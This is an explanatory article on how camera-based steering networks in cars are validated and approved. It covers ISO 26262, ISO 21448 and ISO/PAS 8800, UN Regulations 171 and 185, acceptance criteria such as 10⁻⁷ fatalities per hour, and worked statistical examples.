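# Validating Camera-Based Steering in Automated Vehicles: Standards, Regulation and Robustness Testing

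## How a car steers from camera images and who may approve it

Many modern cars have camera-based steering, in which software interprets images from one or more cameras behind the windscreen and turns the front wheels to keep the car in its lane, follow a bend or, in newer systems, take a junction. In almost every car on sale this is driver assistance, meaning that a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. A much smaller number of vehicles, including robotaxis, drive themselves within limits that their makers set. Both kinds rely on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose numerical settings (parameters) a computer adjusts until the outputs match recorded examples. Engineers do not write down what a lane looks like, so they cannot tell in advance how the software will respond to an image unlike its examples. Regulators used to testing brakes and steering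 columns have had to work out what evidence to ask for when assessing such software.

### From a camera frame to the road wheels

In the older, modular design, separate pieces of software handle each step. The camera delivers a frame as a grid of coloured pixels. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to lane lines, and another program uses the camera's height and tilt to convert them into positions in metres on the road ahead. A planner then sets a path, usually close to the middle of the lane. A controller compares the path with the car's current position and heading, calculates how sharply the car must turn, and sends a command to the electric steering motor, which turns the road wheels by a fraction of a degree. The camera captures the next frame from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats.

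With this design, an engineer can inspect the lane lines, measure them against the real road and trace a steering error to the module that caused it. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, object that hand-designed interfaces between modules discard information that later stages need. They say hand-written rules could handle one stretch of a New Jersey road but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where crews had repeatedly patched the paving. This is a plausible guess about a design that competes with their own.

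An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one network that takes in pixels and outputs a steering command or a trajectory. The usual historical example is DAVE-2, built at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). It takes one frame from one front camera and outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The inverse is convenient because the radius of a straight road is infinite, which makes 1/r zero. Left turns give negative values and right turns positive ones. The front-wheel angle in radians is approximately the wheelbase times 1/r. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres in a bend of 500 metres' radius, the angle is 0.0056 radians, about a third of a degree.

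The NVIDIA engineers collected about 72 hours of driving, paired each image with the human driver's steering, and adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to reduce the average squared difference between its command and the driver's. Ordinary driving includes few recoveries from mistakes, and a network trained without any will slowly drift off the road. So the engineers added images from two more cameras, mounted to the left and right, and images that they shifted and rotated by computer. They labeled each added image with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

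On a typical drive near the company's New Jersey office, DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The simulator used before road tests counted each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, and at that rate 98% means a takeover about every five minutes. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that methods to verify the network's robustness still needed work. By 2020 its successor, PilotNet, averaged about 500 km on highways between takeovers, also with a single camera. PilotNet outputs a trajectory, and a separate controller does the steering.

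One design in current use is openpilot, open-source driver assistance software from comma.ai that works with many production cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with two cameras, one wide-angle and one narrow. A first network condenses the images to roughly 700 bits, about as much as 90 characters of plain text. A smaller network takes the last two seconds of these summaries and outputs a desired curvature (1/r, as in DAVE-2) and a desired acceleration. Car-specific software then converts the curvature into a steering angle or a torque, depending on which the car accepts (release note *openpilot 0.11*).

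The first network also produces lane lines and road edges, but these are only displayed and never used for steering. In a modular car, correct lane lines on the screen would be fair evidence that the steering has the information it needs, but in openpilot they are much weaker evidence. Goff and colleagues gave the software to 500 users for about two months, and with the newer version those users had it switched on for 52% of the distance they drove. This measures whether people found it useful, not whether it was safe.

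These networks have grown much larger. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the image-processing part of a recent openpilot model at 352.9 million parameters, about 1,400 times as many as in all of DAVE-2. The openpilot model can keep a car in its lane and follow the car ahead, but it cannot turn at intersections.

Other companies combine the two designs or take one further. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla trains a single network as a whole, from the controls back to the sensor inputs, as described by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end network to drive and a separate, conventionally engineered safety system as a guardrail. The term "steering network" covers any machine-learned model that uses camera images to determine the car's path or steering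 angle, alone or with other modules.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering society, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both while a human supervises. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within its stated conditions. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a safe stop without help. Level 5 has no limits on where or when the system works.

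Responsibility, far more than skill, separates Level 2 from Level 3. Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets as well as highways, but it is still a Level 2 system. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tells drivers that they may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take it back at once, that cameras and other sensors check whether they are watching the road, and that they remain responsible throughout. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the binding international rule for such systems, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, assistance likewise never transfers responsibility away from the driver. Only an ADS may let the driver disengage, because only an ADS can handle every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain.

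The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. For example, the ODD of an ADS built for motorway traffic jams might be divided motorways with visible lane markings, at up to 60 km/h, in daylight, without snow or roadworks. The car can then drive itself in a queue at noon. If traffic starts to speed up beyond 60 km/h, or fog starts to hide the markings, the car is about to leave its ODD, and the ADS must detect this in time to hand back control or stop.

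For driver assistance, the corresponding limits are the system boundaries, which the manufacturer declares. Under UN Regulation 171, a Level 2 system may fail to recognise some of the environmental conditions that mark these boundaries, because the driver is there to compensate. An ADS cannot rely on a driver in this way, except at Level 3 after a warning, so its manufacturer must show that the system can detect when it is outside its limits.

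### Standards, regulations and permission to sell

Standards such as J3016 and ISO 21448 are voluntary. Experts agree on them, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. NVIDIA described one such case in its early work, when DAVE, a small robot car that preceded DAVE-2, seemed to steer towards the sun whenever it was low on the horizon. A regulation, however, binds every manufacturer that wants to sell in a country applying it. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, and UN Regulation 185 covers vehicles that drive themselves. Regulators also borrow from standards. For example, the introduction to Regulation 171 uses J3016 to place the systems it covers at Level 2.

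Countries also differ in when the state steps in. The European Union requires type approval, in which a public authority examines and approves a type of vehicle or system before it is sold. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the rules (self-certification), and the regulator may act once the vehicles are on the road. Type approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, while under self-certification the regulator has to find and demonstrate any problem, often after crashes.

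Tesla's system has gone through both. In the United States it is on sale and faces federal investigations after crashes and reports of traffic violations, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. In the Netherlands, RDW approved it on 10 April 2026 after examining it for a year and a half, though RDW warns that the American and European software versions are not comparable. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its figures. RDW now wants reports monthly instead of yearly.

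RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it does not define a relevant incident. Fatal crashes in western Europe are rare, a few for every billion kilometres, so most groups of ordinary drivers would cover 24 million kilometres without one. Outsiders cannot check much of the remaining evidence, since RDW withholds what Tesla regards as commercially sensitive. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) *Q&A* (2026), the member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on extending it to the whole Union, and the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

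Engineers distinguish two jobs for an examiner, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that a system which meets its specification is also fit for its purpose, on real roads and with real users. A system can pass verification but fail validation. Goff and colleagues, for example, compared three versions of their steering network on 1,500 recorded stretches of road. The version trained only on recorded human driving came closest to the human path, with an average error of 0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394 for the others. They then let each version steer in a simulator, where that version settled into a sensible lane position in 5 of 24 trials and the other two did so in all 24. If the specification had required only low error on recordings, the version that steered worst in the simulator would have scored best in verification.

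### Corruption, distribution shift and attack

Researchers use three terms for the ways an image can cause a steering network to make mistakes. One is corruption, a degradation of the image, such as blur, noise, fog or glare, that leaves the correct steering unchanged. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) relied on this property in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*. They added artificial rain and fog to road images and counted a network's steering angle as correct if it stayed close to the angle the network gave for the original image.

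Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. NVIDIA encountered it before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. The team had tuned the car on data from the demonstration course during an unusual rainy spell, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. It also failed to stay in its lanes after workers changed the fences and banners around the track, although the lanes were the same. New training data from the site fixed both problems. The team could collect this data because it knew where the car would drive.

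An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input, meant to make the network fail. Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, attacked steering networks with two standard methods that calculate which small pixel changes will increase the error most. Their best plain network had a mean squared error of about 0.053 on ordinary images, or a typical steering-angle error of 13 degrees. Under the stronger attack, at its weakest setting, the mean squared error rose to 4.763, or about 125 degrees. These attacks changed stored image files, whereas an attacker on the street would have to alter the road or get into the car's electronics.

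These terms overlap, since a corruption missing from the training data is also a distribution shift.

- Fog that a researcher adds to a clear recording is a corruption, because the road beneath it has not moved. Real fog also makes other drivers slow down and switch on their lights, and for a network with little fog in its training data it is a distribution shift too.
- A dirty lens is a corruption. It is nastier than random noise, because the smear sits in the same place in frame after frame and the next image does not put the error right.
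- A foreign lane marking is a distribution shift and no corruption at all: the picture is perfectly sharp. At German roadworks yellow lines override the white ones, so a network from a country without that rule may follow the wrong pair.
- A new camera supplier brings a distribution shift that is easy to miss. Colour, sharpness and lens distortion change a little in every frame, and no single image looks faulty.
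- A sticker that somebody places on the road to deceive the car is an adversarial attack. A strip of tar that happens to resemble a lane line may have the same effect on the steering, but it is a distribution shift.

A manufacturer can survey roads to estimate how often its cars will meet misleading strips of tar, but a survey cannot show how often attacks will occur, because an attacker chooses whatever method works.

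A manufacturer selling a steering network and the authority judging it face three questions. What must the manufacturer show before and after the car goes on the road? How can anyone test the network against conditions as varied as fog, unfamiliar markings and a replacement camera? Do good test results show that the car is safe enough to approve, or only that the network does well on the tests?

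## Wrong steering without a fault, and how safe is safe enough

Engineers have traditionally judged a steering system by asking what happens when part of it breaks, such as whether the car pulls to one side when a sensor drifts. ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions can come from random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, or systematic faults, such as a programming error present in every car of the series.

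### Rating a hazard from A to D

An ISO 26262 analysis starts with the whole car. Engineers take a hazard, such as the car unintentionally steering out of its lane, and rate it for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rises with the share of driving in which the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the driver and other road users can hardly prevent the harm.

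Together the three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If no rating is zero, the level depends on the sum of their digits. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower sums call only for ordinary quality management. Unwanted steering at motorway speed can kill (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and a driver with both hands off the wheel may have no time to react (C3), so the level is D. If the manufacturer limits the motor's torque so that almost any driver can overpower it, controllability improves to C1 and the level drops to B.

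A higher level requires stricter reviews and tests. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Engineers calculate this rate instead of measuring it by driving. They look up the failure rate of each sensor, resistor and chip, then add up the rates of the combinations that would cause unwanted steering.

No such parts list exists for a neural network that misreads the road. Suppose a road crew has sealed a crack with tar, leaving a dark, shiny seam that veers towards the verge. The steering network treats the seam as a lane line, and the car follows it. No component has failed. The processor computes correctly and the software is the version the engineers released, so self-diagnosis finds nothing, and the car would do the same at the next such seam. A second computer running the same network would reach the same wrong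 answer. The software company itemis points out that a second camera of the same type merely duplicates the weakness.

The line between a fault and this kind of weakness is partly a convention. ISO (2022) accepts, in the introduction to ISO 21448, that such weaknesses could be called systematic faults. Steering along tar, for example, is not what anyone intended. ISO separates the two because ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe when it works as intended, and its methods are designed to find departures from that intention. They are little use for judging whether a function is good enough for a wet road when it works as well as anyone could make it work.

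EU law makes the same distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards without any system fault. Its examples of operational hazards include missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

### Low sun on a wet road

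A car with lane-keeping steering is driving on a two-lane road just after rain. The sun is straight ahead, a few degrees above the horizon, and the wet asphalt reflects it into the camera as a broad white streak. The streak hides the worn lane paint, and the sharpest line left in the image is the edge of the streak, which slants towards the oncoming lane.

Under ISO 26262, the team rates the hazard and looks for faults that could cause it. The camera's exposure control might jam and turn every frame white, the image memory might freeze on an old frame, or the program that detects a dazzled camera might crash. For each fault, the engineers add a check, such as a counter in every frame that reveals a frozen picture, and a safe state, such as warning the driver and fading out the steering torque. The finished design can satisfy level D and still follow the streak, because none of its parts has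 failed.

ISO 21448 covers the remaining hazards. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO says is particularly important for functions that use machine learning. This case has two performance insufficiencies, or limits of technical capability. The camera cannot record very bright and very dark areas in one frame, and the network is poor at finding worn paint in glare. There may also be an insufficiency of specification, for instance if the requirements covered low sun and wet roads separately but never together.

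Neither does any harm until a triggering condition activates it. A car with such a weakness may steer correctly all summer, until low sun, water and worn paint combine to trigger it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead. The weakness is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign, on that road, look like a car.

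Under ISO 21448, a team first describes the function, its design and its known limits. For low sun, this description includes the windscreen, because a greasy film on the inside spreads glare over the whole picture. ISO lists the windscreen's optical properties as relevant to a camera. The team then identifies hazards and evaluates their risk, without assigning a level from A to D, and sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

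Next the engineers search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They can compute how often the sun stands close to the direction of travel on each stretch of road, and weather records give a rough idea of how often the surface is wet at the same time. They test the system on recordings or simulations of such hours and judge whether its response is acceptable. If it is not, they have several remedies, and each has a price:

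- A camera with a wider brightness range costs money, and the network then needs new training images.
- Switching the function off when the sun is low and the wipers have just run takes away the help when a dazzled driver would most like to have it.
- Handing control back to the driver gives it to somebody who faces the same glare.

After any such change, the team updates its description of the function and repeats the analysis. Once the design settles, the team plans the tests, evaluates known and unknown scenarios, and decides whether to recommend release. The 2022 edition added a clause requiring the manufacturer to watch after sale for problems that the tests missed. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers errors inside the trained network. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) outlined that document's scope while it was still a draft.

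In a driver assistance system, wrong steering alone usually doesn't cause a crash. In ISO's example of a Level 2 highway system with a camera that watches the driver, harm requires a wrong trajectory, an inattentive driver and a monitoring camera that fails to notice the inattention. These are not independent on the November road, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. The low sun that hides the lane paint also makes the driver put on sunglasses, which may hide the eyes from the monitoring camera. Even a driver who watches the road sees the lane lines little better than the network does.

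### Known and unknown scenarios

Teams that apply ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they know them and whether they are hazardous, which gives four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: low sun, dry road, fresh paint. The team has tested this and the car keeps its lane. | Area 2: low sun, wet road, worn paint. The team has watched the car follow the streak. |
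| **Unknown** | Area 4: an oddly coloured concrete surface that nobody has tested and the network handles well. | Area 3: a combination that nobody has thought of and that would send the car out of its lane. |

Nobody can give a current example of an Area 3 scenario, because a scenario leaves the area once someone identifies it. The changed fences and banners that NVIDIA's car encountered in Las Vegas in 2017 were in Area 3 until the car failed to stay in its lanes. In *What is SOTIF*, the simulation company Ansys describes finding unknown hazardous scenarios first, then making them harmless by improving the system or keeping it out of those conditions. The low-sun scenario would move from Area 3 to Area 2 when a test driver reports a swerve, and to Area 1 once a retrained network passes its tests. Retraining can also make other scenarios hazardous, because the new network may handle them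 worse than the old one did.

Engineers can write a test for each known hazardous scenario. Unknown ones need other evidence, such as long drives on varied roads or simulations with randomly chosen conditions. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones.

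A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of that likelihood. Suppose test drivers record 400 steering errors and sort them by cause, and 12 causes occur exactly once. The chance that the next error will have a cause nobody has seen is then about 12 in 400, or 3%. The estimate holds only for roads and weather like those of the test drives.

### The criterion and the comparison behind it

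An acceptance criterion states the level of risk or performance that a system must meet. It may be a number, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, or a principle, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. In one of ISO's examples, an unwanted correction by a lane-keeping system pushes the car sideways much as a gust of wind does. Because drivers cope with gusts, a manufacturer can use gusts to decide how strongly the system may intervene.

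A validation target is a result the manufacturer uses to argue that it has met the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of a stated length. One criterion may need several targets. Targets are easy to confuse with criteria, but a car could meet the target "no lane departure in 1,000 hours" and still kill far more people than human drivers do.

Every criterion depends on a judgement about which risks are unreasonable. ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which is hard to test. The European Commission instead considers a risk unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations within the ODD. In a white paper, BMW Group and other companies aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning less risk overall than with average human driving.

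Under the UN rules for automated driving, an ADS must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages.

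This comparator also works where no statistics exist. No country counts deaths per hour of low sun on wet roads with worn paint, but most people know that a careful driver in those conditions lowers the visor, slows down, leaves more room and steers by the verge or the car in front. A system that holds 80 km/h and follows its best estimate of the lane does worse than that driver, even if it has never crashed.

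The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules, is preparing guidance on how to apply the comparator. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording that treats the competent and careful driver as a general, technology-neutral concept. Under this wording, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may combine several approaches, none of which is presumed better than another. They need to select, process and interpret data about human drivers appropriately.

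The guidance gives examples of two kinds, reference-driver approaches and behaviour-based approaches. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the UK had proposed both in May 2026. A reference-driver approach would compare the system with a model or data set of human drivers in the same situation. A behaviour-based approach would start from what a good driver does, such as slowing down when dazzled, and check whether the system does it. The guidance is still a draft, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

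### Objections to the careful driver

Critics doubt that anyone can define this driver precisely. The UN rules for automated lane keeping include mathematical driver models, which engineers run through the same simulated conflicts as the system under test, such as a car cutting in. The system should do at least as well as the model. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman examined such models and concluded that they need substantial improvement to be used in regulations. For example, the models don't reflect how urgent a situation is. If a model drives worse than a careful person, a mediocre system can beat it and pass. A model of how people react to a car cutting in is also of little use for judging how a system handles glare.

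The proposed guidance addresses part of this, because it doesn't require manufacturers to rely on a particular model. But that freedom also lets two manufacturers set different safety thresholds, and an authority with few specialists may not notice which is lower.

Drivers also differ from place to place. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) lists traffic conditions, perceived risk, personal preferences and culture among the things people adapt their driving to. *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, similarly notes that the weight drivers give to fairness, politeness or short travel times varies with the local population. The draft mentions national differences but does not resolve the problem. Countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept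 one another's approvals, so the authority that grants an approval may also be deciding which country's drivers set the standard in other countries.

Some critics think the bar is too low, since a machine that never tires and looks in every direction ought to do better than any human. The European rules partly accommodate this view, because they require a manufacturer setting its criteria to also take account of the state of the art in technology. Other critics think the bar is too high. If a system is worse than a careful driver but better than an average one, keeping it off the road leads to more deaths, at least where it would have replaced average drivers.

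That last condition matters most. A robotaxi may replace a professional driver or a bus. It may also work only in fine weather, when ordinary drivers are safer too, so comparing it with a national average over all weathers would make it look safer than it is. The European definition avoids this problem by requiring comparable services and situations within the ODD.

A harder problem is that machines and people make different mistakes. A steering network might prevent every crash caused by drowsiness but occasionally follow a streak of light into oncoming traffic, which few alert drivers would do. Comparing total deaths lets the lives saved offset the lives lost. A scenario-by-scenario comparison avoids this, but it covers only the listed scenarios, and almost any machine will do worse than a careful human driver in some of them. The UN principle also requires the system to be free from unreasonable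 risk, which at least gives an authority grounds to refuse a car that performs well on average but terribly in one foreseeable situation.

Explaining all this to the public is also difficult. British law has a similar benchmark, the careful and competent driver. In a study for the Department for Transport, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues call for more research on how to communicate it.

### Ten to the minus seven

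Annex II of the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. A footnote suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation for bringing an ADS to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The manufacturer may use other metrics if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the rules but did not change this annex.

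At an average of 50 km/h, 10⁻⁷ per hour is two deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the rate expected in ordinary traffic in the safer European countries. This is a modest criterion, but it is hard to demonstrate by driving.

Suppose fatal events occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through one hour without any is about 1 − λ, and the chance of getting through n hours is about e^(−λn). Now suppose that a fleet has driven n hours without a fatal event. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

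e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

To bring this bound down to 10⁻⁷ per hour, n must be about 30 million hours. At 50 km/h that is 1.5 billion kilometres, which would take a thousand cars driving day and night almost three and a half years. If one fatal event happens, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the requirement grows to 47 million hours.

The test can also fail a system that deserves to pass. At a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet would have an average of three fatal events in 30 million hours and only a 5% chance of none. Even a system ten times safer would have at least one fatal event about one time in four.

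The 24 million kilometres that RDW reports for Tesla's system in the Netherlands are about 480,000 hours at 50 km/h. If nobody died, the upper bound on the fatality rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, some 60 times the indicative figure. That figure was written for vehicles without a driver. Human drivers were supervising Tesla's system, so even this bound applies to the driver and the software together.

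The calculation rests on assumptions that rarely hold for long:

- The rate is constant. Cameras age, windscreens get scratched and traffic changes.
- The software does not change. After an update, the old hours count only if the manufacturer can argue that the new version is at least as safe, and for a retrained network that argument is hard to make.
- The driving is representative. Thirty million hours in dry Arizona would include very little low sun on wet roads, and risk differs from one kind of weather to another.
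- Each fatal event kills one person. The footnote counts deaths, while the formula counts events, and a bus crash may kill many.

### Evidence that does not wait for deaths

Engineers can shorten the test by counting something that happens more often than a death. Take the low-sun hazard, with invented numbers. The team allots it a tenth of the total, 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Suppose that there is something to hit in one in ten of the wrong steering movements, that the supervising driver fails to correct one in a hundred of those, and that one in ten of the resulting crashes is fatal. The tolerable rate of wrong movements is then

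10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

or one in 10,000 hours. By the same rule of three, 30,000 representative hours without a wrong movement would be enough, where waiting for deaths would have taken 300 million.

The test is shorter only because of the assumed fractions. Without a supervising driver, the factor of one in a hundred disappears and the requirement rises to 3 million hours. If glare makes a supervising driver miss one wrong movement in five, the requirement is 600,000 hours. A manufacturer that presents the short test therefore also has to present evidence that the fractions hold in the conditions where the hazard occurs.

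Near misses offer another shortcut. The November 2026 draft of UNECE's *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) lists monitoring after sale as a topic. A European Commission paper of October 2026, also listed by UNECE, tested warning measures on an American collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. These scores are respectable, but they do not establish that a fleet with fewer near misses will also have fewer deaths. Distance to the vehicle ahead is also a poor warning of a car drifting sideways into an empty verge.

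Scenario tests can reproduce rare conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, on a test track or in a simulator. If the car makes 3,000 independent passes without a wrong movement, the 95% upper bound is one wrong movement per 1,000 passes. The team can multiply this by how often cars meet the condition to bound how often wrong movements would occur in it on the road. Passes over the same 200 metres, with the same paint and the same sun, are not independent, so 3,000 of them are closer to one test than to 3,000.

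The UN negotiators have built their rules around combined evidence of this kind. At the March 2026 session of the UN forum for vehicle regulations, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the texts prescribe no single "bright-line" performance metric. Given the arithmetic, it is hard to see how a rule that relied on road mileage before approval could have worked.

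Tests of the camera and the network on their own provide the cheapest evidence, and engineers can repeat them after every update. They can run a new version of the network overnight on 10,000 images of wet roads in low sun and check where it places the lane line. These tests measure error in metres or degrees, but the acceptance criterion is about harm. To connect the two, the team must also show how often such glare occurs on the road and how far the car drifts before the image clears.

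## What the standards ask of a machine-learned component

An engineer who tests a steering network on 10,000 images of wet roads needs a pass mark, which has to follow from the risk allowed for the whole car. The main guide to setting it is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). This is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard because it needs less agreement among member countries.

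### Scope and safety-related properties

The document applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it covers driver assistance as well as automated driving systems. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which are used in nearly every steering network.

ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI system as an "item or element that utilises one or more AI ...". *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) contrasts this with the definition in the general vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, which covers any engineered system that generates forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Lane-keeping software without a trained model could therefore count as AI under ISO/IEC 22989 but not under ISO/PAS 8800. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*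 (2025), a pre-processing component without AI stays under ISO 26262 even if it belongs to an AI system. One example is the code that crops the camera image before the network receives it.

ISO distinguishes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It adapts ISO 26262 for errors caused by malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. Hazard analysis is outside the scope and is done by the vehicle team, which passes safety requirements to the AI team. The AI team refines these into requirements on the model and its data, and reports back what the model cannot do.

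ISO takes its AI definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety definitions, and it treats safety-related properties as a subset of the properties in that vocabulary. For a steering network, these are the most relevant:

- Robustness is the ability to maintain the level of performance under any circumstances, for example when fog washes out the picture.
- Reliability is consistent intended behaviour. The network should give the same good path on the hundredth pass as on the first.
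- Resilience is quick recovery after an incident, such as a second of blinding sun at a tunnel exit.
- Predictability lets other people make sound assumptions about the output. The engineers who write the steering controller depend on it.
- Controllability means that a person or another system can intervene. ISO 26262 uses the same word for a driver's chance of avoiding harm, so here the two vocabularies do conflict.

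In machine learning, generalisation usually means performing well on data that were not in the training set. A network can be robust without generalising. For example, it may handle noisy images of German motorways but fail on Japanese lane markings. ISO's August 2024 draft covered out-of-distribution data and distributional shift in an annex of example measures. That annex is informative, as are those on safety properties and performance metrics, so a developer can conform without following them.

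### What it asks about robustness

No camera can keep its performance "under any circumstances", because sometimes there is no light. The practical obligation comes from the binding clauses. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes many of them. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote the example for the British Standards Institution (BSI).

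Under these clauses, the team must define the input space, which is the range of conditions and images the component has to handle. It must trace every AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of insufficiency. Its test cases must adequately verify the requirements within the input space, and each must have a pass/fail criterion. If the component meets a requirement in only part of the input space, the team must report this to the people responsible for the vehicle.

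None of the clauses Hawkins quotes specifies a corruption, a severity or a minimum score. The developer chooses all three, so two manufacturers can conform with very different tests. One may test fog down to 50 metres' visibility and another only down to 300. The second manufacturer then has to deal with thicker fog in some other way, for instance by declaring it a system boundary.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, considers a Level 2 function that allows hands-off driving on motorways. The perception software might mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway and offer the function there. Under ISO 26262, the paper assigns this hazard no integrity level, because the driver is responsible for activating the function in the right place. Under ISO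 21448, it finds a risk that needs further assessment, and it then applies ISO/PAS 8800.

The proof-of-concept example defines robustness as less than 1% loss of accuracy with a position error of 5 metres, blurred or noisy frames, or light to moderate rain or fog. It defines reliability as at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. These two reliability figures conflict, because the component must also compute its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, and 99% accuracy at that rate would allow 1,800 errors. Counting only errors that persist could reconcile the figures, but that rule would have to be stated. Neither reliability figure comes from ISO/PAS 8800.

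Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that developers check such choices by estimating the remaining risk from tests and comparing it with a vehicle-level target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developer tightens the requirements, for instance by making the system hand back control when its confidence falls below 0.85 instead of 0.80.

### A stop-sign detector, step by step

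Hawkins follows one component through most of the process, a neural network that finds traffic signs in camera images for an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The team derives three requirements for the component from this number, the frequency of signs, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking performance. The component must detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must rarely report a sign that is not there. It must also place a real sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

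A detector could meet the first requirement if it detected 19 of every 20 stop signs in all their frames but never detected the twentieth. It would reach 95%, but the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify how many frames per sign the car needs, and a requirement per sign would rule out such a detector.

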